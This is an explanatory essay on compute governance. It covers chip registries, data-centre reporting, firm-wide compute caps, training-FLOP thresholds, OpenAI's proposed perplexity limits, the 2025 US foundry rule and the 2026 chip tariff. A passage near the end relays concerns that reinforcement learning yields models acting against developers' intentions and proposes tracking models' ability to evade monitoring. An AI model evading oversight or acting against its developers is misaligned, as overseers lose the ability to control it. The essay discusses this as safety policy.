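# Regulating AI chips rather than each firm's use of computing power, and why search queries resist regulation

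## Computing power and the points at which it can be regulated

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms. Developers need many specialised chips to build a model and more to run it for customers. Governments have begun to use that need to influence the industry, an approach researchers call compute governance. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

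A government that regulates computing power has to choose whether its rule applies to chips, the data centres that house them, everything a firm computes, or one kind of computing work. That choice determines who must report, what inspectors can check and how firms might get round the rule. A regulator can count chips because they are physical objects, but the same chip can train a new model one day and answer search queries the next, so counting chips does not directly show how they are used. The central question is how much a government can still achieve by regulating chips, and what it can do about the uses that a chip count does not reveal.

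### Chips, speeds and amounts

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that AI requires. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on all of these chips, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, has become the usual yardstick, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

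A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP per second measures speed, and laws use both. The H100 chip has an on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its unit. At that speed, one H100 would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the speed, so US export rules multiply speed by bit length, in a measure called total processing performance.

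A cluster is a group of chips that work together as one system. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that performs around 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The whole cluster would therefore perform around 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. OpenAI's newer site in Abilene, Texas, should reach more than 250 times that.

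Training is the computing that sets a model's parameters, its internal numbers. xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. At full rated speed, that many H100s would finish the work in 29 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

Inference means running the finished model to produce an output. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per parameter for each token, the unit of text (about three quarters of an English word) that language models read and write. A model that uses 100 billion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-word answer, or 0.13 seconds of one H100 at its rated speed. Nearly two trillion such answers would take as much computation as training Grok 4. A service with a billion users who each asked for ten answers a day would reach that total in about six months.

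These calculations are rough, especially for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI), Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while rated 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only rated speed would have missed much of that growth.

Most AI computing probably goes to inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites company estimates from around 2021 that put inference's share at between 60% of machine-learning energy at Google and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Much of this inference is for search, voice recognition and translation. The leading AI labs use a smaller share of their computing for inference because they do so much research. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's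 *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Four points at which a rule can apply

| Where the rule applies | Who reports | What the regulator counts | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | Maker, seller or exporter, and later owners if there is a registry | Chips, their rated speed, their holders | The seller, or an owner who hides a transfer |
| The data centre | Owner or operator of the site | Installed chips, total FLOP per second, location | The owner or operator |
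| The firm | The company that uses the computing, with its cloud suppliers as a check | FLOP or chip-hours over a period, on owned and rented chips together | The company |
| The workload | The developer, usually with an outside auditor | FLOP in one training run, or chip-hours for each kind of work | The developer, for doing forbidden work or for mislabelling it |

Export controls on AI chips apply at the moment of sale, when the seller needs a licence to ship them. A chip registry, which would record who holds which chips and where, would extend control beyond the first sale. An Anthropic employee set out one version in a personal essay for the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and they already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. The registry would list each number with the chip's owner and be updated whenever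 a chip changed owners, was damaged or was retired. A government agency would most plausibly run it, though an international body or an industry association could too.

A general limit on chip sales would affect many users besides the top AI labs. Epoch AI has pointed out that these other users hold much of the world's AI computing power.

**The data centre.** The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast networking between its machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. About 50,000 H100s would reach that threshold at their rated 8-bit speed. GPT-4's cluster was thirteen times too small to meet it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

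Outsiders can check some of what an operator reports. Big sites need rows of outdoor cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI uses these images and public permits to estimate what each site holds. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large data centres, in operation or under construction. Together they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, so a rule confined to sites of that size would leave out most AI computing.

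A per-firm limit caps all the computing that one company uses, or requires the company to report it, wherever the chips are. Ownership records are a poor guide to this total because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

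A regulator with legal access to company records could narrow those ranges a good deal, but it would still have to decide which company to attribute some of the computing to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the labs' models for their own cloud customers, on machines that the labs may not control. Epoch AI estimates that a lab's total changes by 10 to 25% depending on how one counts this work.

A **workload** is a particular job that chips are doing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing rule that applies to workloads. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission. This kind of rule covers a single training run and nothing else the firm does with its chips.

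*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every chip-hour with the type of work, the user and, for inference, the model. Each company sorts the hours into categories such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle time. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies it. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real liability, for instance by placing the figures in financial disclosures. They concede that they cannot precisely define research that makes models more capable, the category their scheme most needs to measure.

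Some proposals consider both a firm's total computing power and the type of work it is used for. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring each AI company to devote a minimum share of its computing, say 70%, to inference for outside users, with auditors inside the company to check. The share is easy to calculate once someone has sorted the workloads. The essay in Asterisk lists fines, criminal penalties, confiscation of chips and halting a training run midway as sanctions. It calls for enforcement within weeks or months because developers release models so quickly.

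### Four properties, and how they hold up in use

The standard case for regulating AI through computing power comes from Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied easily, and a government can do little to restrict them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Human talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

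One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. After the chips are sold, a regulator has to deal with their owners instead, who are also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This makes the owners easy to find. But several of the five rent chips to large numbers of customers, and the companies also run many products of their own, so a regulator can know who owns the chips without knowing what they are used for.

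Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a chip. Whoever holds the chip can do this, most simply by unplugging it, and computing that one user takes up is unavailable to anyone else at the same time. A seller loses this power on delivery. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing in the country. An owner can also grant remote access, which lets distant customers use the chips over a network without receiving them. After a sale, the power to exclude belongs to the owner, so a government needs the owner's cooperation or a law that binds the owner.

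Large clusters of AI chips can be detected, though a single chip is easy to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and need a building that is hard to miss. Sastry and colleagues note that an operator could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that even a regulator who finds it will not know which models run there. To find out, the regulator would need the owner to monitor and report what the machines do, which raises privacy concerns, and to separate AI from the ordinary computing that most data centres also host. Similarly, Epoch AI's analysts can watch a data centre being built and often still not know for sure who uses the computing inside.

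Computing capacity is easy to quantify because anyone can count chips and look up their rated speed. Evidence of how much computing a chip has actually done, and for what purpose, is in the operator's records. Sastry and colleagues note that developers have no fully standard way of counting the computing used even for training runs. A cloud company that rents out its machines knows somewhat more than an outsider. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, it can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, at what times and with how much internet traffic. This information gives a decent estimate of total chip-hours and some indication of whether the customer is training a model or serving one.

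*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the point that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but objects that policymakers have assumed their existing instruments are technically feasible without demonstrating it. The objection seems strongest against rules on workloads. Counting chips as they leave the factory needs no new technology, but checking what they compute without exposing trade secrets or customers' data needs quite a lot of it.

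Sastry and colleagues focused mainly on using computing power to regulate the development of the most advanced models, which takes thousands of chips in one place. They wrote that regulating every instance of a deployed model is neither feasible nor desirable, and that controls on computing power work less well for small deployments because running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it.

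Large platforms are a harder case because they own so many AI chips and use them for different purposes. Google and Meta each use their chips both for a frontier AI lab and for recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, products or advertisements a person sees. A regulator that knows how many chips Google has can work out the most computing power it could use for training or for answering searches, but not how Google divides the chips between the two. Epoch AI tries to separate frontier AI work from core business such as ad recommendation at both companies, but concedes that the distinction "is not necessarily a clean one".

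## Limits on how much computing each firm uses

A regulator that knows how many chips a firm uses can turn the count into an amount of computing by multiplying four numbers:

computing used (FLOP) = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a firm has 500,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the rating of an H100 for 16-bit numbers. Their combined rated speed is 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, they perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 30 days (2.59 million seconds). American lawmakers have used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold at which training a single model triggers legal duties. The firm passes that amount in under six days and performs about five times as much in a month.

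The chip count and rated speed can be found in purchase records, cloud contracts and data sheets, but the share of rated speed achieved is recorded only in the firm's own logs. Forty percent is a good figure for a large training run. Chips generating answers for users often achieve much less because they have to wait for data from memory. At 10%, the same firm's total would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the logs, an outsider can only assume 100% and calculate a ceiling of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A rule could avoid this problem by counting chip-hours instead, and this firm has 360 million a month, but an idle chip would then count as much as a busy one.

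The formula does not account for what the chips were doing. The month's total is roughly the computing it took to train Grok 4, or would take to give users two trillion long answers. A company could therefore reach the same total by training a frontier model or by serving customers without training anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that inference for a widely used system can add up to several orders of magnitude more computing than its training.

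A cap on a firm's total computing lets the firm choose what to cut. A lab that cares most about its next model could turn customers away and keep its research at full size, the opposite of what most supporters of a cap want. Dean and Larsen would instead cap only the share of computing that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. But the amount of computing a percentage cap allows for research grows with the firm's total. At 15%, a firm with 500,000 chips could use 75,000 for research, and if it doubled its fleet to serve more customers, it could double its research too.

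### Whose computing, and in what units

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 of its chips from a cloud company. The national figures will count those chips twice if both companies report them, and omit them if each leaves the reporting to the other. The obvious solution is for the lab to count the computing and the cloud company to confirm the number. President Biden's 2023 order included part of such a system. It called for cloud providers to adopt know-your-customer procedures, partly to find out whether foreign firms were training models in American data centres, according to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024).

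This works less well when a customer buys a finished service instead of renting chips. A start-up that pays for access to a lab's model uses the lab's chips, and the lab records this as serving a customer. If the start-up uses the model for AI research and the results reach the lab, the lab benefits from research that its limit did not cover. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of this route and of labs using a competitor's public model for their own research.

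A firm could also avoid a cap by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. Under a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a month, the firm with 500,000 chips is well over the limit, but if it splits them equally among five subsidiaries, each performs about 10^26 FLOP and complies. A workable rule has to add up the computing of all companies under common control, as tax and competition law often do. Joint ventures are harder to count. If two labs each own half of a company with its own cluster, a regulator could assign half of the computing to each parent, or assign each job to the parent that ordered it. Giving the venture its own cap would give labs a reason to set up more ventures.

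The total also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. If the example firm moved all its work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its total would double to about 10^27 FLOP with the same chips and time, so a cap in FLOP would penalise it for an efficiency gain.

A firm could use the same effect to stay under a cap on its research share. For example, it could give half its chips to research in 16-bit arithmetic and half to customers in 4-bit arithmetic, which runs about four times as fast on chips that support it. Customers would then account for four of every five operations, and the firm could report a research share of 20%. Multiplying each operation by its bit length, as US export rules do for speed, brings the share back to 50%. Dean and Larsen instead convert the hours of every type of chip into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Firms would have to publish their conversion ratios.

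All these figures come from the firm itself. Lifland wants auditors to check that the known chips are doing what the firm says and that the firm has no others. Hiding a large number of chips is probably difficult, since chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers have their own records. Mislabelling work on known chips is easier. Dean and Larsen think that their basic scheme would fail against firms under strong pressure to cheat, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Six percent of the example firm's monthly computing is still 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run three times the size of the EU's threshold. Dean and Larsen also worry about executives who lie and staff who conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Firms might also drift towards work that the rule measures badly, even if nobody explicitly deceives the auditor.

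Auditors would see information that firms want to keep from rivals. Even a published total of the computing a firm uses for research, updated every two weeks, might show competitors when a large training run had begun. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be, why companies should trust them and how they would keep the information secure. They suggest collecting only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. They expect some companies to object even then. Secrecy seems a weaker objection to a firm-wide total than to inspections of individual jobs, because the total reveals little about how a model works and large firms already need to track chip-hours for their own budgets.

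### Thresholds for a single model

Most laws that mention FLOP apply the number to the training of one model, not to a firm's total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can argue otherwise. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

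The threshold for a training run in Biden's order was ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned runs of that size. This duty also ended when President Trump revoked the order.

Bernabei and colleagues give both thresholds in operations per second, a common mistake. The thresholds in the laws apply to the total number of operations over a whole training run. Reaching 10^25 operations per second would take ten billion chips of the kind in the example.

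Lawmakers also have to decide what belongs in that total. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* contrasts this with the EU's method, which adds up all the computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. When the paper came out, the stages after pre-training took far less computing than pre-training itself. Labs have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback on the results, so counting only pre-training now leaves out more than it used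 to.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the computing used for training every nine months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The article recommends using thresholds only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having some way to update them. A cap on a firm's total computing would weaken in the same way, because the firm could get more capable models from the same amount of computing each year.

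California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law requires disclosure but does not limit how much computing anyone uses. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start reporting how they divide their computing in these frameworks.

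The table shows how the two laws now in force, and a hypothetical cap, would apply to the firm that performs 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a month.

| What the firm does with its chips | EU systemic-risk duties (a model above 10^25 FLOP) | SB 53 (a model above 10^26 FLOP) | Cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a month for the whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one model | Apply | Applies | Over the cap |
| Trains 60 unrelated models of equal size | Do not apply | Does not apply | Over the cap |
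| Serves customers with another company's model | Do not apply to this firm | Does not apply to this firm | Over the cap |

The per-model laws don't cover the 60 smaller models, which could include a great deal of useful research. The cap on each firm's computing covers them, but it also applies to a company that does no research.

### Rules for the company as a whole

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for "entity-based regulation", in which lawmakers regulate the companies that do the most AI development instead of starting from the properties of each model. One trigger they suggested was annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. They argued that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, including how well it secures its models and what it does with them before release. Their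 proposal covered which companies should have safety duties and did not include a limit on computing. SB 53's revenue test goes part of the way towards entity-based regulation.

The same reasoning supports limiting how much computing each firm uses. Only a few companies work at the frontier, so a regulator can concentrate on them and leave universities and small businesses alone. A firm-wide limit also covers chips that a company designs for its own use, which a rule on sales would miss.

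A firm-wide limit also covers small experiments. Lifland argues that delaying large training runs without slowing the research behind them would create a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that labs have found but not yet used. A lab could apply them all at once when the regulator approved its next run, causing a sudden jump in capability, or another country could steal them in the meantime. This is a strong reason to prefer a firm-wide limit if the aim is to slow AI development, but it matters less if the aim is only to make sure someone tests each large model before release.

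A California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026 would put this idea into law. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could use no more than a certain percentage of their computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. They would also have to wait a certain time before using a new model to automate their own research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting time.

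In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see many flaws in it. Their biggest worry about its design is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. A lab could do its research with smaller models, which better algorithms may have made as useful as older, larger ones. They also object that the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer with many types of chip could divide work among them in whatever way made its research share look smallest.

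Independent checks on how developers say they divide their computing would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit developers before then. Fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day, but only the state's attorney general could bring a case. The fines might deter outright lies, but they would do less to stop a developer from measuring its research in ways favorable to itself. For the first 18 months, the cap would therefore rely heavily on the companies' good faith.

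### Limiting capability instead of computing

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would not require counting chips. It uses a standard test of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Developers give the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and lower scores on either measure mean better predictions.

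In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training models to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness it. Pachocki, who also published OpenAI's own scores, wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

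Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the approach on 30 November. They wrote that labs should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

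Perplexity does have an advantage over FLOP because it reflects better algorithms. A lab that trains a stronger model with the same amount of computing will usually get a better perplexity score, but its FLOP count will stay the same. For this reason, a commenter from METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

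However, comparing scores between companies is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.65. If the limit required an average loss of at least 0.7, the second model would breach it and the first would be well within it. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, as long as everyone used the same test passages. The labs would also need to keep those passages out of their training data.

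Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), relays Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

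Similarly, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own scores as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, mostly through training done after pre-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on perplexity alone would not have covered most of this progress.

Kaplan also thinks a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And if a limit covered only pre-training, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.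 Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

A firm-wide count of computing would at least include reinforcement learning, which runs on the same chips as everything else, so it could be useful alongside a limit on perplexity. But a limit on perplexity would not restrict the computing used to answer users' requests, because a model's perplexity is the same whether it answers one request or a trillion.

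## Rules on the making and sale of chips

To enforce a rule on the making or sale of chips, regulators need only count the chips as they pass through a small number of companies, whereas a limit on each firm's use of computing power depends on logs that only the firm has.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips to sell, while Google, Amazon and Meta design them mainly for their own data centres, often with help from a specialist such as Broadcom. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the design onto silicon wafers. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

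Most accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this itself, and ASE and Amkor are the largest outside packaging firms. Foxconn, Quanta and other manufacturers build the finished units into servers for data centres, where five American companies own 71% of the computing power.

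| Step | Main firms | Rules that could apply | Covers chips that a platform designs for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom | Government approval of designers | Yes |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Licence, reporting duty or quota | Yes |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Export licence or quota | Yes, if the chip uses HBM |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Duty to attest what is in the package | Yes |
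| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Tariff, or a record of serial numbers | Yes, if the servers cross a border |
| Sale | Nvidia, AMD and, increasingly, Google | Export licence, quota or sales tax | Only if the platform sells them |

Fabrication is the most attractive step to regulate because one company does most of it and every design has to go through it. A quota on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also restrict all the big designers at once, but some accelerators, such as those of the American company Cerebras, keep their working memory on the processor and don't use HBM.

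Most of these steps happen outside the United States, which fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. To get around this, its export rules also cover foreign-made chips that are the "direct product" of American technology, software or tools, as advanced chips almost always are. Few other governments could regulate foreign-made chips this way.

### The 2025 rule for foundries

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring foundries to check more carefully whom they make chips for. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia accelerator might design its own chip and order it from a foundry through a shell company, misstating the chip's speed.

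Foundries could not easily tell whether a customer's chip would end up in a product that broke the rules. Their contracts could forbid them to examine the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. Under earlier guidance, they were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But a customer could order a chip with slightly fewer transistors and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the legal limit.

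The new rule reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to memory) from a reasonably modern production process is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The foundry then needs a licence to ship it, unless one of these conditions holds:

- The US government has approved the designer, or the designer is "authorised", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and agrees to let the foundry report on it.
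- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries of concern, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

The agency chose these tests because companies in the supply chain can apply them without trusting the customer. A foundry knows which production process it used, and the company that packages the chip knows what went into the package.

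Foundries must also report to the agency every quarter on their authorised customers, giving each designer's name, its products and the quantity sold. The agency gave foundries this job because few of them can make such chips. By comparison, its first lists had 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. The agency expected the whole rule to add only 375 licence applications a year.

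Two of the terms were due to change after publication. Since 13 April 2026, a designer outside the approved list can count as authorised for only 180 days after it applies for approval. The licence requirement originally covered shipments worldwide because it worked together with a companion rule, the AI Diffusion framework. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that framework.

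The quarterly reports come close to a census of new AI chips, but they leave out the companies that matter most for domestic regulation. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers, which include Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. This exemption makes sense for a rule meant to keep chips away from China. A government that wanted to know how many TPUs TSMC made for Google each quarter could extend the reports to approved designers, and the agency has kept the option of imposing reporting duties on them.

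### The 2026 tariff

A tariff affects the price of imports without limiting their quantity. The United States has charged a 25% tariff on certain AI chips since 15 January 2026, under the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026).

The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow bands of speed and memory bandwidth, and to products that contain them. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, a law firm's note, cites a White House fact sheet that names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as covered chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and Google's Ironwood TPU are too fast for either band.

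Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if it is for one of seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. The proclamation defines a data centre as a site that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI "inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". A company answering search queries therefore gets the same exemption as a lab training a frontier model. The size requirement favours the largest operators, since 100 megawatts is enough for roughly 80,000 H100s, not counting the power for cooling. A smaller operator has to qualify under one of the other exemptions or pay the tariff.

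According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. A 25% charge on all of them would have raised about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow bands probably explain much of it too, because many new servers contain chips that the tariff does not cover.

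The tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that the chips must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which makes them subject to the tariff. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules this out, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes.

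The same licences cap total shipments to China at 50% of equivalent shipments to American users. Applicants must also certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the quota would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Actual imports may be lower, because China's government has reportedly been approving them selectively and requiring some buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well.

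### What a broader tariff would do

The proclamation allows a second phase with wider tariffs. The Commerce Department had to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that the report was still unpublished in late August. The exemption was still under review in October. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said a broad tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

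The most detailed estimate of the effects comes from an opponent of such tariffs, CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data centre, and would put about $900 billion of planned American investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. The first figure is plausible, since chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. The second depends on how strongly companies react to higher prices. CCIA also argues that the supply of these parts cannot keep up with demand, which casts some doubt on the second figure. If buyers are already queuing for chips, some would pay the extra and others would take the place of those who dropped out. The stronger version of CCIA's argument is that the chips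 would go to data centres in other countries instead.

CCIA's figures also show why customs records are a poor measure of computing power. The number of processing units imported from Mexico, where many servers are assembled, fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. A regulator who counted these units would have recorded a decline while AI computing was growing enormously.

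A tariff adds little to the cost of any one use of a chip. A 25% tariff on an H100 at its original price of $34,000 adds $8,500, or about 19 cents an hour if the chip runs continuously for five years. If a 1,000-word answer takes 1.3 seconds of the chip's time, the tariff adds less than a hundredth of a cent to the answer's cost. Training a model the size of Grok 4 would cost about $34 million more, assuming the chips average 40% of their rated speed.

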